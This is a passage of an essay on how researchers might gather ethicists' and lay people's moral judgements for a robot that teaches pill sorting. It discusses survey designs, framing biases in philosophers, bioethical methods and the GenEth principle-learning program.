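Danielson (2015) describes N-Reasons, an online platform that makes people give reasons without leaving researchers hundreds of comments to classify. Participants choose yes, neutral or no, then either write a reason or vote for reasons that earlier participants wrote. Groups averaged 53 people, and a typical participant saw four to six reasons, ranked by votes. His Robot Ethics Survey had 826 participants, but on one of its nine questions only 112 reasons received votes from anyone besides the person who wrote them.

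That question was about a driverless train that will kill five people unless it turns onto another track, where it will kill one. Only 37% said that it should turn. In an earlier study by another researcher, 90% approved when a human bystander made the same choice. But many participants assumed that the train could stop, or thought that it should be able to, and recorded this view as "neutral" or "no". Others blamed the people on the tracks, but disagreed among themselves about whether the train should turn. These figures alone therefore do not show that people hold machines to a stricter rule against killing.

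For comparison, Danielson used a student's survey, run on the same platform, about a human bystander. Almost half of its participants (36 of 73) supported a reason for answering "yes" that assumed turning the trolley would avoid the problem. None of the reasons blamed the victims. He considers this comparison tentative because the two surveys had different participants and surrounding questions. In a third experiment, about a driverless car that had accidentally killed a child, the most popular reasons blamed the parents, the child or the car's maker. The groups were small and their answers varied widely.

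These people were mostly students and members of the public, but ethicists can also mentally alter a scenario. An ethicist who rejects false praise may be imagining that the instructor suggests a cup of tea and tries again later. The simplest way to find out is to ask for a reason.

In N-Reasons, people read earlier reasons before they answer, so their answers aren't independent. Danielson found that small groups could converge on a single reason, so this would be a bigger problem with 22 ethicists than with 826 participants. For example, the first Kantian to respond might determine what everyone else says about Kant.

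The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, avoids this by having each expert first answer alone and give reasons. A coordinator circulates the answers and reasons without names, and the experts answer again, usually for two or three rounds. For the pill lesson, one ethicist might remind the others that a learner can consent to encouragement, and several might revise their Kantian answers. That would be a better reason to change than learning that nineteen colleagues disagree, so the coordinator might do better to circulate the reasons without the vote counts. The first-round answers are also worth keeping, because later agreement can hide that the theory was unclear to begin with.

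Three rounds of 40 judgements would require 120 judgements from each ethicist. The coordinator can reduce this number by repeating only the questions on which the ethicists disagreed.

### Asking which theory a person holds

A shortcut would be to find out which moral theory someone follows and then work out their judgements from it. Seakgwa (2024), in *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users' Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, tested three ways of identifying a person's theory. The aim was to help ordinary users choose a theory for a machine without knowing terms such as "deontology".

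One prototype had 34 questions from psychological scales, most of which asked how far people agreed with general statements. Another had 31 short scenarios about values such as care, loyalty and fairness. In a third, people read thought experiments and chose one of four principles to apply to each. The software then classified each person as a utilitarian, a deontologist, an egoist or a believer in divine command theory, which holds that morality depends on God's commands.

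Forty people started and 20 provided usable data. Seventeen were computer science students, and three came from an online group for philosophers. Each person used only one prototype. Three people tested the scales, nine the value scenarios and eight the thought experiments. Afterwards they judged new scenarios and rated plain-language statements of the four theories.

The classifications were poor guides to the new judgements. For three of the nine people who had used the value scenarios, the theory the software assigned also scored highest on the new scenarios, and for one more it tied for first. Seakgwa concludes that one can't predict the moral judgements of at least some users, even with established scales. This may be because, as psychologists who developed one of the scales had already suggested, ordinary people have broad moral tendencies but nothing as consistent as a theory.

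The study was too small to show which prototype was best. With groups of this size, it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.9 or more. Across all 20 people, agreement with the statement of utilitarianism was almost uncorrelated (−0.04) with utilitarian answers to the scenarios. That figure may need checking, because one results table lists scores of 50% on a nine-point total, which whole-number answers can't produce. The table's column headings are probably in the wrong order.

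Two of the participants specialised in moral philosophy, and the software classified both as utilitarians. One described their own view as "a kind of utilitarian virtue ethics/ethics of care", most of which the software could not record.

Researchers who ask ethicists what a named framework implies need their judgements about particular cases, such as the one about the pills. They don't need to know which theory each ethicist believes, and an ethicist's statement that they are a Kantian can't replace their judgement about a case.

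### The cost of more detail

In 2020 each ethicist had to answer thirteen questions under five frameworks, for a total of 65 judgements. The eight versions of the pill lesson accounted for 40 of these. At half a minute per judgement, all 65 take just over half an hour.

Now suppose the researchers add three yes-or-no facts: whether the pills are dangerous, whether a nurse checks them, and whether the learner asked for encouragement. Each fact doubles the number of versions, so there are now 64. Judging every version under five frameworks takes 320 judgements, or two hours and forty minutes, for the pill lesson alone.

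A fractional design reduces the work by including only some combinations of facts. The three new facts have eight possible combinations. A researcher might choose these four, in which each value appears twice. The last column gives the answers of an imaginary utilitarian who objects to false praise only when the pills are dangerous and nobody checks them.

| Pills | Does a nurse check? | Did the learner ask for encouragement? | Is false praise acceptable? |
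|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dangerous | No | No | No |
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless | No | Yes | Yes |

This utilitarian doesn't care whether the learner asked for encouragement. But in the smaller set of four lessons, false praise is acceptable in both lessons where the learner asked and in only one of the two where they didn't, so the researcher would conclude that the request matters as much as the danger. In the full set of eight, false praise is acceptable in three of the four lessons with a request and three of the four without, so the apparent effect disappears. The smaller design confounds the effect of the request with the joint effect of danger and checking.

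A larger fraction is safer. A well-chosen half of the 64 versions lets researchers separate the effects of each fact and each pair of facts, provided that no three facts have a special effect together, but it requires 160 judgements. Sixteen versions would require only 80, but they allow only fifteen independent comparisons, too few to estimate the 25 effects (seven for single facts and eighteen for pairs). Anyone who agrees with Dancy that a fact's importance depends on the rest of the situation will be reluctant to assume that combinations of three never matter.

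The researchers could instead split the versions among the ethicists. If each of 22 ethicists judged eight of the 64 versions, each would make 40 judgements, but the average version would have fewer than three judges. If a theory left half of those judges uncertain, the version would have little more than one definite answer under that theory. The researchers would then need a statistical model to estimate ethicists' views on each version, and many of the robot's stored cases would be the model's predictions. Two versions might also receive different answers because different people judged them. Giving everyone a few versions in common would help the researchers identify stricter ethicists.

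Another way to split the work is to ask each ethicist only about the two frameworks they know best, which reduces the number of judgements per ethicist from 65 to 26. But Kantians would then supply most of the Kantian answers and utilitarians most of the utilitarian ones. If the answers differed, it would be hard to tell whether the difference came from the theories or the people.

Some researchers let respondents decide how much of a survey to answer. The survey for Cal State Fullerton's *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Social Robots* has four sections of fifteen questions, and people may leave after any section. This is considerate, but the people who finish may be unusually patient or interested in robots. If everyone takes the sections in the same order, the last one will have the fewest answers.

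### Truthful encouragement

In the 2020 pill questions, the researchers asked lay people and ethicists only about false praise. Neither group could choose truthful encouragement, such as praising the learner's patience and offering to look at Wednesday's pills together. Anyone who favoured this had to answer no, as did anyone who thought the instructor should just list the mistakes.

For a utilitarian, the missing option can change the answer. If there is a 95% chance that the nurse checks the pills, the invented values used earlier make false praise worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 40 = 0.85. That is better than bluntly correcting the learner (0) but worse than honest praise for effort (2). Two utilitarians who agreed on every fact and number could still give different answers if only one of them had thought of honest praise.

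The vignettes in the Cal State Fullerton survey end with the question of whether the robot should obey. In the section on robot-assisted suicide, a respondent may well think the robot should refuse and also call for help, but answering "no" records only the refusal.

Another team, which wanted rules for a hypothetical care robot, gave people a list of twelve actions and asked them to tick every one they considered permissible. In the scenario, a patient called Annie refuses her medicine and will become ill without it. Six of the actions might affect her privacy, from doing nothing to texting a list of people chosen by her doctor. The other six might affect her autonomy, from accepting her decision to holding her down and giving her the medicine by force. People went through the list once for each of eight possible illnesses, from mildly impaired vision to acute schizophrenia, so each person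 made 96 judgements.

The team recruited people through Mechanical Turk and kept 223 of the 304 who finished. For about half of the 96 combinations of action and illness, more than 75% of respondents agreed. The team derived five rules:

- The robot should always repeat its request that the patient take the medicine.
- It should never restrain a patient.
- It should always take some action when the illness is acute schizophrenia.
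- When the illness is severe, it should record the refusal and inform a doctor or a trusted person.
- It should never restrict a patient's autonomy over one of the milder illnesses.

The team had hoped to find rules that nearly everyone accepted, but 75% agreement can leave a quarter of people opposed. Respondents also did not agree very closely on which actions were the most intrusive. Agreement between their rankings was 0.37 for privacy and 0.64 for autonomy, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team suspects that people made different assumptions about the robot and the situation, and expects more agreement about a real robot in a particular place.

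The severity of the illness affected the answers. One can calculate from the team's regression that the share of permissible actions rose by about 10 percentage points for autonomy and 22 for privacy from the mildest illness to the most severe. The difference between those two increases narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers could measure the effect of severity without asking anyone whether it mattered to them.

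Ticking a list is quick, but an empty box may mean either that the respondent objected to the action or that they overlooked it. A list also requires a separate set of judgements for each theory, so ethicists applying five theories to the same 96 combinations would have to make 480 judgements.

### What "uncertain" should mean

In the earlier example of 22 ethicists applying justice theory, eight say no, two say yes and twelve are uncertain. An ethicist might answer "uncertain" because a fact is missing, the theory is unclear or the theory is unfamiliar to them, and researchers should respond differently to each reason.

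If the twelve have barely read Rawls, the researchers can set their answers aside, and eight to two is a fair summary of informed opinion. If they all want to know how dangerous the pills are, what the theory implies probably depends on the danger, and the robot's designers should find a way to supply that fact. But the twelve may know Rawls well, have all the facts they want, and still be unable to say what his theory implies, or doubt that it applies to a conversation. Describing the pills in more detail wouldn't help then, but a Delphi round might. If it didn't, the researchers could record that the theory has no clear answer.

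An ethicist may have more than one of these reasons, so the form should let them tick several. It is best to ask how well they know each framework in separate questions before the scenario, because people who don't know a theory well sometimes give definite answers too.

### A better pill questionnaire

The questionnaire below is an illustration, not a tested design. It begins with what the robot would know and then adds one fact.

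1. The ethicist says how well they know each of the five frameworks and skips any they don't know.
2. They read: "An older adult is learning to sort pills. Half are in the wrong place, and the learner is very frustrated. The instructor wants the learner to keep practising."
3. Under each framework, they decide whether an instructor who knows only this may make each of four remarks: "It's all correct", "You're doing well", "You've worked hard, so shall we check Wednesday together?" and "Half of these are wrong". They can answer "acceptable", "unacceptable" or "can't say".
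4. If they can't say, they tick one or more reasons: a missing fact, an unclear theory, or not knowing the theory well enough.
5. For each framework, they write down the one fact most likely to change their view of "It's all correct". This applies to people who gave definite answers as well, since those answers may rest on a guess. They write in a blank box, because a list would put ideas into their heads.
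6. A researcher supplies the fact, tossing a coin to decide which way it goes, and the ethicist judges the four remarks again.
7. The ethicist says how they would have judged "It's all correct" if the fact had gone the other way.

The order of the frameworks and remarks should vary between ethicists, since order can influence philosophers' answers too.

One ethicist's answers about "It's all correct" might look like this. They are invented, but they follow the arguments about each theory given earlier.

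| Framework | First answer | Fact wanted | Fact supplied | Second answer | If it had gone the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Unacceptable | Does anyone check the pills? | A nurse refills the organiser after each lesson | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Kantian ethics | Unacceptable | Did the learner ask for false encouragement? | No | Unacceptable | Can't say: unclear theory |
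| Justice theory | Can't say: unclear theory | None | None | Can't say | Not applicable |
| Ethics of care | Unacceptable | Does the learner have advanced dementia? | No | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| Virtue ethics | Unacceptable | Are these real pills? | Yes | Unacceptable | Can't say: unclear theory |

On the 2020 form, this ethicist would have given four noes and an "uncertain". Here, the robot's designers also learn that the utilitarian answer could reverse if a nurse refills the organiser. They can store the first answer for lessons in which the robot knows nothing about a nurse, and the reversed answer for lessons in which it knows that she refills the organiser. If the ethicist finds the remark about checking Wednesday together acceptable under every framework, the robot can make that remark while the other questions remain open.

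The questionnaire has its own biases. Asking people again after they learn a new fact may suggest that they ought to change their minds. To measure this, the researcher could give a few ethicists an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the organiser, and count how many change their answers. With only 22 ethicists, though, this comparison would detect only a large effect. People also ask for facts they already think are important, so their reactions to those facts may not be typical.

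This method is also slow. An ethicist who knows all five frameworks makes 20 judgements about the remarks, names up to five facts, makes the 20 judgements again, and answers up to five questions about the alternative. That is up to 50 responses for one version of the lesson and 400 for all eight, compared with 320 judgements in the full vignette design. The researchers could use the method for one or two versions, see which facts ethicists request most often, and then vary only those facts in a shorter set of vignettes.

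## Why should a machine follow ethicists?

Researchers could use a careful questionnaire to find out exactly what 22 ethicists think Kant's theory implies about false praise, but they still wouldn't know whether a robot ought to follow the theory.

### What a theory implies and what is right

An ethicist who thinks Kant was wrong about almost everything can still explain what his theory implies for the pill lesson. A question that begins "according to Kantian ethics" tests only this kind of knowledge. *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation*, a paper about ethicists who advise hospitals, calls a good knowledge of theories, principles and arguments the "unproblematic" meaning of ethics expertise. The more controversial kind is normative expertise, the ability to find a good solution to a moral problem and justify it as better than the alternatives.

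The 2020 survey drew on the ethicists' knowledge of theories. To turn an answer into an instruction for the robot, its designers need a further premise, which is the second line of this argument:

1. Kantian ethics forbids the instructor to say that the sorting is correct.
2. The robot ought to do what Kantian ethics requires of the instructor.
3. Therefore, the robot ought not to say that the sorting is correct.

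The ethicists supplied only the first line. The second is a moral claim, and an ethicist who ticked "no" under Kantian ethics may well think it is false. Designers could use a weaker claim, such as "an act is probably wrong if Kantian ethics forbids it", but they would have to defend that too.

Designers who used the lay respondents' answers would instead need the premise that an act is acceptable if most adults think it is.

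### Training, time and information

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that moral philosophers have some normative expertise because they know the concepts and arguments, have practice in spotting bad reasoning, and can spend their working lives on questions that other people have to fit in around a job. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, summarises Singer's view that a moral expert gathers information, assesses its relevance, combines it with a basic moral position, and eliminates bias.

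The pill survey gave the ethicists little chance to do this, because they couldn't look for the facts it left out. Singer's argument is a good reason to ask an ethicist for a considered view after a few weeks of reading about medicines and talking to patients, but a much weaker reason to trust quick answers to a short description. Training may still have helped some of the ethicists notice that information about the pills' danger was missing.

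Few people claim as much for philosophers as Singer does. The philosophers interviewed for *Philosophers in research ethics committees* did not see themselves as ethics experts, apparently because they thought an expert was someone who knows better than others what is right or wrong. But their committees had recruited them for their knowledge or experience of ethics, and they broadly agreed that their background gave them something to contribute.

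### Disagreement, testing and deference

Philosophers with plenty of training, time and information still disagree. Sarah McGrath argues that this should worry anyone who claims moral knowledge. If someone disagrees with you about a moral question, and you have no more reason to think they are wrong than that you are, you should take seriously the possibility that you are mistaken. The robot's designers have a similar problem if a utilitarian and a Kantian are equally well qualified, because their qualifications give the designers no reason to follow one over the other. But the two may agree completely about what Kant's theory implies, so their dispute doesn't cast doubt on their knowledge of it.

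It is also hard to check whether an ethicist is right. Anyone can compare a year of weather forecasts with the year's weather. After a pill lesson, an observer can find out whether the learner took the wrong medicine, but no similar observation would show whether the lie was wrong.

Hospitals face this problem when they evaluate their ethics consultants. *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics* examines guidance from the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, under which evaluators ask whether a consultation led to decisions consistent with established ethical standards. One example in the guidance is telling patients about a medical error that seriously harmed them, which it describes as a relatively new standard. A consultant who had recommended telling patients before the standard existed would have done badly on this test, despite presumably being right.

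Richter makes a similar objection to building a moral machine solely by imitating human experts. Engineers would have no benchmark for the correct answers, because moral views differ between people, societies and periods. This is a serious problem for a machine meant to settle every moral question, but less serious for a pill robot, since hardly any moral code would permit an instructor to risk poisoning a patient for a pleasant afternoon.

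Another doubt concerns deference, which is accepting a moral judgement on someone else's word. Alison Hills distinguishes moral knowledge from moral understanding, which requires grasping why something is right or wrong. A trainee who believes a trustworthy ethicist may know that false praise about pills is wrong. But without understanding why, the trainee can't work out whether it would also be wrong if the "pills" were coloured beads.

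A robot with a stored "no" is in the same position as the trainee. A common objection to moral deference is that someone who defers fails to use their own judgement. This objection applies to the robot's designers, who could ask the ethicists for reasons and decide whether those reasons are good, but not to a robot that has no judgement to use.

### Should ordinary people decide instead?

In *A Robot Ethics Dilemma*, the survey team considers whether a robot should follow folk or expert judgements. The team's main worry about folk judgements is the fallacy of common practice, the mistake of thinking that something is right because most people do it. Many drivers speed on highways, for example, but that doesn't make speeding right. The team also doubts whether different cultures share the same core values, and whether those values stay the same over time. It is hardly more confident about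 ethicists, who disagree deeply and may be experts in ethics without being experts on how people and robots interact.

The speeding example doesn't quite fit the team's data, because it concerns what people do, while the survey asked them what was okay. Plenty of drivers who speed would admit that they shouldn't. But a majority can also approve of something wrong, as many societies once approved of slavery.

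Ordinary people may have a claim to be heard even if they are no better at ethics than ethicists are. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, point out that experts on hospital committees often have different values from the local community. Because the public pays for public hospitals, people have some right to have their values represented, and they may stop supporting a hospital that ignores them. The same argument would apply to a robot that a public clinic buys.

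The survey team suggests looking for acts that both groups accept, because agreement makes it more likely that an act is appropriate. How much more likely depends on whether the groups make the same mistakes. Suppose the majority of each group answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both majorities are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 64 out of 68 cases, or about 94%. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 80%.

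"Applying ethical theories with limited information" suggests that when people disagree, a machine could arguably act in a way that at least some of them would consider reasonable, preferably when little is at stake. This might be acceptable in a board game, but not in decisions about someone's heart medicine.

### Are philosophers' judgements more reliable?

Psychologists have found that irrelevant details affect ordinary people's moral intuitions. Some philosophers reply that their training makes their intuitions more trustworthy. Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, explains that these philosophers often compare themselves with mathematicians and physicists, whose conclusions nobody doubts just because lay people make mistakes in those subjects. According to Tobia and colleagues, this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's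 and are less open to irrelevant influences.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested whether the order in which people see cases influences their moral judgements. They used several kinds of moral problem, including trolley problems and pairs of cases that differ only in luck, such as a drunk driver who kills someone and one who gets home safely. Order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's.

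In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then gave philosophers a better chance to show their skill. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two cases about a runaway boxcar on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In one case, someone saves five people by diverting the boxcar onto a track where it kills one (Switch). In the other, someone saves the five either by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path (Push) or by pulling a lever that drops a person into its path (Drop).

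Half the participants also had to wait 15 seconds before each question, with instructions to use the time to think of arguments on both sides and other ways to describe the case.

On average, people rated Switch at 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it after Push or Drop, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Their ratings of Push differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. The share who gave Push and Switch the same rating was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first. Order effects were not significantly smaller among philosophers than among the others. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated their two cases alike when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The shift was smaller among the remaining philosophers (42% to 52%), but not significantly so. The people who had to wait took about twice as long to answer, but order seemed to influence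 them just as much.

The same participants also judged disasters. In one version, 800 people are expected to die. One program will save 200 of them. The other is a gamble, with a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saving nobody. Another version describes the same options by how many people will die. Among philosophers who had not yet seen a similar case, 32% chose the gamble when the question was about people saved, and 79% when it was about deaths. The figures for everyone else were 43% and 83%. If a panel of 22 voted in the philosophers' proportions, the gamble would get about seven votes with the first wording and seventeen with the second, so the wording would change the majority decision.

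Some people might have had a good reason to answer the two versions differently. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, and "600 people will die" means at least 600, then the safe option is better in the "saved" version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation. If it were right, the wording would matter just as much in the second case a person saw as in the first, but answers to the second case were closer to those that the opposite wording had produced when people saw it first.

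Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found something slightly more encouraging. They tested moral philosophers and lay people on five framing effects. In one scenario, Carl sees a shark approaching five swimmers and could lure it away with loud noises, but a fisherman is swimming in its new path. Participants rated their agreement with the claim that Carl should make the noises. For some, the claim ended by mentioning that this would save the five swimmers, and for others that it would kill the fisherman.

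With all five scenarios combined, the wording significantly affected both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for lay people, but not significantly so. When the scenarios were considered individually, the wording significantly affected philosophers only in a version of the disaster problem, while it affected lay people in the shark scenario too. Wiegmann later conceded that the shark result would not remain significant after correcting for the number of effects tested, although he expected a new study to replicate it. He and Horvath conclude that philosophers may resist particular biases better than lay people do, but that experiments are needed to find out which ones.

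A pill survey could easily have a similar bias. It could accurately describe false praise as something that "will keep the learner practising" or that "will leave the pills in the wrong places". Researchers could test for this bias by giving each description to half of a large group of ethicists.

None of these experiments asked people to judge the cases under a named theory, so they are evidence about philosophers' own moral judgements. Naming a theory may give some protection against the effects of wording. A utilitarian who cares only about the expected number of survivors can calculate that it is 200 under either program, and will have no preference however the question is worded. A virtue ethicist has to imagine what an honest and kind teacher would say, and the wording could influence what they imagine. If so, the utilitarian answers in a robot's store of cases would be more stable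 than the virtue-ethical ones, but this needs testing.

The order of cases may also influence which principles philosophers accept. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing cases in one order, and 46% did after seeing them in the other. (The doctrine implies that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect.) The 2015 study didn't find this difference, but few of its participants answered under conditions close to the original ones. If the effect is real, designers should be careful about discussing a particular case with ethicists just before asking them which theory a robot ought to follow.

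### Medical ethics without grand theories

Bioethicists have decades of experience giving moral advice to people who have to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* describes a brief "heroic" phase, beginning in the early 1970s, when philosophers expected to solve medical problems by applying theories such as utilitarianism or Kant's. But doctors had to make decisions while philosophers still disagreed about which theory to use and, even when they shared one, about what it implied.

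Theories also tended to be too general to determine a decision. Norman Daniels spent decades developing a Rawlsian account of health care, and eventually accepted that the theory was not detailed enough to settle questions such as rationing without fair public deliberation. It is therefore unsurprising that some ethicists were unsure how to apply Rawls to a sentence about pills.

Another objection, a democratic one, is that patients deserve policies whose reasons they can understand, but some philosophical theories are so technical that most people lack the time or inclination to learn them.

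Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived casuistry, an older method of judging a new case by finding which paradigm case it most resembles, where paradigm cases are ones on which nearly everyone agrees. For the pill lesson, one paradigm might be a nurse who hides a dosing error from a patient, which is clearly wrong. Another might be a running coach who tells an exhausted beginner that they look great. The instructor wants to encourage someone, as the coach does, but the learner will rely on the statement when taking medicine, so the lesson seems closer to the nurse's case. If the lesson used coloured beads instead of pills, it would be closer to the coach's.

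Casuists say that people can often agree about a case without agreeing on the reasons. Toulmin saw this on an American commission on research ethics, whose members agreed on some contentious questions about research with prisoners and children, although they would never have agreed on their deepest reasons.

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed using principles more specific than a whole theory: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice. In the pill lesson, beneficence may favour encouragement, while autonomy and non-maleficence count against the lie. If a nurse refills the organiser, the concern about harm mostly disappears, but the one about autonomy remains.

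Neither method easily solves the problem of missing facts. Casuists begin by listing in detail who did what, where and for how long, but a sparse scenario doesn't include all of those details. They also rely on judgements about cases, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman found to depend on the order in which the cases are presented. However, order changed ratings of Push much less than ratings of Switch, so people's views of clear paradigm cases may be more stable than their views of difficult ones.

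Defenders of theory reply that nobody can compare cases without some idea of which similarities matter. A robot's designers must supply that idea when they choose its measure of similarity. Principles can also conflict, as beneficence and autonomy do here, and then people need a reason to favour one of them. Henry Sidgwick recommended utilitarianism partly because it could settle conflicts between ordinary duties. Theory can also expose inconsistencies. Medical ethics gives great weight to patients' choices, yet research rules protect volunteers from risks that some of them would willingly accept. And some disputes, such as those about the moral status of embryos, are themselves philosophical.

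Many bioethicists now use a compromise called reflective equilibrium, in which they adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. A more ambitious version also requires them to make a reasoned choice among the major moral theories, which brings back the original disagreement.

The five frameworks probably give the same verdict on false praise, so it is not much like the dispute over embryos. Theory may be more useful here for finding the facts that could change that verdict.

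### What would people say if they knew more?

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want a machine to predict what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. They begin with a surgeon who learned at three in the morning that a kidney was available and had a few minutes to choose a patient. He was half asleep, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others.

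In their method, researchers first ask the public and hospital staff which features of patients should and should not affect who gets a kidney. They edit the list and check it with new participants. They then present pairs of patients in which the features conflict, ask who should get the kidney, and train a model to predict each person's choices. In preliminary surveys, almost everyone agreed that urgency and time on the waiting list should matter and that race and religion should not. People were more divided about criminal records and dependent children.

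The next step is to correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias. The idea comes partly from Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Researchers could give different people no information, some, or a lot, and compare their judgements. They could also vary the number of features to find out when people get confused. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that confusion might be hard to distinguish from a reasonable response to context, and they had not tested all of these proposals when they wrote.

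Both the surveys and the questionnaire for ethicists would help identify what a robot should know for the pill lesson. If people knew more about medicines and how learners respond to criticism, their judgements would rest on fewer guesses.

But the robot would still have to act without knowing whether a nurse checks the pills. The model might predict that informed people would accept false praise if a nurse does and reject it if not, but the robot wouldn't know which prediction applied.

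Averaging the two predictions can give the wrong answer. Suppose everyone shares the invented values used earlier, on which false praise is worth +3 with a check and −40 without one. Everyone then accepts the praise if a check is certain and rejects it if there will be none. With a 0.9 chance of a check, the weighted average of the two predictions is 90% acceptance. But if researchers told the same people about the 0.9 chance and asked what to do, they would all reject the praise, because its expected value is −1.3.

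The robot therefore needs people's evidence-relative judgements, which researchers could ask for directly. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg already plan to study how probabilities affect moral judgements, but they expect this to be difficult because most people do not understand probabilities well.

Correcting for bias can also remove useful information. *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference* describes a hypothetical survey in which people prefer to save women over men. Respondents whose preference looks like prejudice might live in a society with far too few women and worry about the social consequences. Similarly, people who object more strongly to deceiving a 75-year-old than a 45-year-old may be assuming that the older person takes more dangerous medicine. If so, a researcher who removed the effect of age would also remove their concern about danger, which the scenario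 gave them no better way to express.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest handling framing effects by predicting what people would judge after seeing both wordings. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants saw both, in different disaster stories, and the first wording still influenced their second answer. Researchers would probably have to average over both orders, and the average may not be anyone's considered view.

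Even a perfect prediction of ethicists' judgements couldn't guide the robot without a further premise. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat the judgements of ideal judges as evidence of whether an act is right or wrong, but don't claim that the judges' approval or disapproval makes it so. Their premise is easier to accept than the premise that the robot ought to follow Kant, because most people already agree that ignorance and bias make moral judgements worse.

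### The case against artificial moral experts

Richter doubts that machines which give moral guidance will make their users better people. The machines' ethical assumptions are often hidden. He cites research in which recent versions of ChatGPT gave mainly utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, which a user might not realise. In rule-based systems, the developers decide in advance which principle overrides another, and a user can't discuss the reasons with the machine. Richter also thinks that people need some resistance to develop their own judgement, such as a friend or teacher questioning their ideas, and that a machine may just give them the answers they want to hear.

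Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the danger to people's moral skills is overblown. Their surgeon would still make the decision. The machine would be trained on his past judgements and corrected for bias, and if it disagreed with him at three in the morning, he would have a reason to stop and think. That would exercise his moral skills, provided he didn't get into the habit of giving in.

A pill robot acts on a moral judgement instead of advising someone who will decide. Its designers know which framework each stored answer came from, but the learner won't unless somebody explains it. Richter accepts that systems with a narrow purpose, such as household robots, are easier to test for safety than general chatbots. A clinic could count the pills put in the wrong place after the robot's lessons, but this would not show whether the robot had treated the learners with respect.

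Richter's own account of moral expertise is fairly modest because it doesn't require experts to know a moral truth hidden from everyone else. They need to be able to clarify concepts such as harm, judge which principle suits a situation, and use analogies and counterexamples well. Richter acknowledges that nobody can identify this competence in a machine without clear criteria, and leaves most of the work of developing them to future research.

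A robot that retrieves the ethicists' "no" does none of this, though the ethicists may have done it all in their heads before they answered. If a nurse objects that the answer makes no sense for a learner with advanced dementia, the robot can't reconsider it. On Richter's account, the clinic would still need to be able to reach an ethicist who could reconsider the answer.

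## How do the judgements become a machine's choice when theories disagree?

Suppose the robot knows that a nurse refills the pill organiser after every lesson. A utilitarian may now recommend false praise, while a Kantian still forbids it, but the robot can say only one thing to the learner. Its designers could look for cases on which ethicists of every theory agree, and generalise from those. They could also have the robot follow one theory at a time, or give each theory a weight and combine the results.

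### Learning a principle from agreed cases

Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe GenEth, a program that turns ethicists' verdicts on particular cases into a general principle. They think machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists disagree, so they use only cases on which ethicists agree.

An ethicist describes each possible action by its morally relevant features, such as harm or respect for autonomy, and rates how far each is present with a whole number. Each feature has a matching duty, either to minimise it (harm) or to maximise it (respect for autonomy). An action then becomes a list of numbers, positive where it satisfies a duty and negative where it violates one. As in Ross's theory, one duty can override another.

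The main example is a car that can take over from its driver and has five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's control, keeping to the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. In one case, the driver is weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking over scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0), and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). The ethicist prefers taking over, so the program subtracts the scores for leaving the driver alone from those for taking over and gets (0, 2, −2, 0, 0). Taking over is two points better on staying in lane and two points worse on respecting the driver's control. This is a positive case. The program also reverses the signs to make a negative case, which is a preference that must not follow from the principle.

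A principle consists of one or more alternative conditions, each of which sets a minimum for some of these differences. If two actions meet any of the conditions, the principle ranks the first action above the second. The program finds the conditions by inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for a logical rule to fit a set of positive and negative examples. It works like this:

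1. Start with a single condition that accepts every pair of actions, because each minimum has its lowest possible value.
2. Raise the minimums until the condition excludes all the negative cases.
3. If it now excludes some positive cases too, add another loose condition and tighten it until it accepts at least one of those cases and no negative ones.
4. Repeat step 3 until the principle accepts every positive case.

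In the Andersons' first case, a driver changes to a clear lane to avoid an object ahead. The ethicist would leave this driver alone, which is two points better for the driver's control than taking over and no different otherwise. From this case alone, the program learns to prefer any action that is no more than one point worse for the driver's control. The case of the weaving driver doesn't fit that principle, because the ethicist would take over even though that is two points worse for control. The program then learns from both cases that an action is preferable if it is at least one point better for staying in lane, or no more than one point worse for both staying in lane and control.

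The Andersons prefer conditions like these to a fixed weight for each duty because they had shown in earlier work that simple weights can't capture how duties interact. For example, in the principle they learned from all six driving cases, keeping to the speed limit counts in favour of taking over unless taking over would make imminent harm to someone much more likely.

To use the principle, a machine compares its possible actions two at a time. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) describes this as a sorting routine that puts actions in order of ethical preference. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the machine can also explain its choice by reporting how two options compared on each feature and which part of the principle decided between them. A designer can then trace that part back to the original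 cases.

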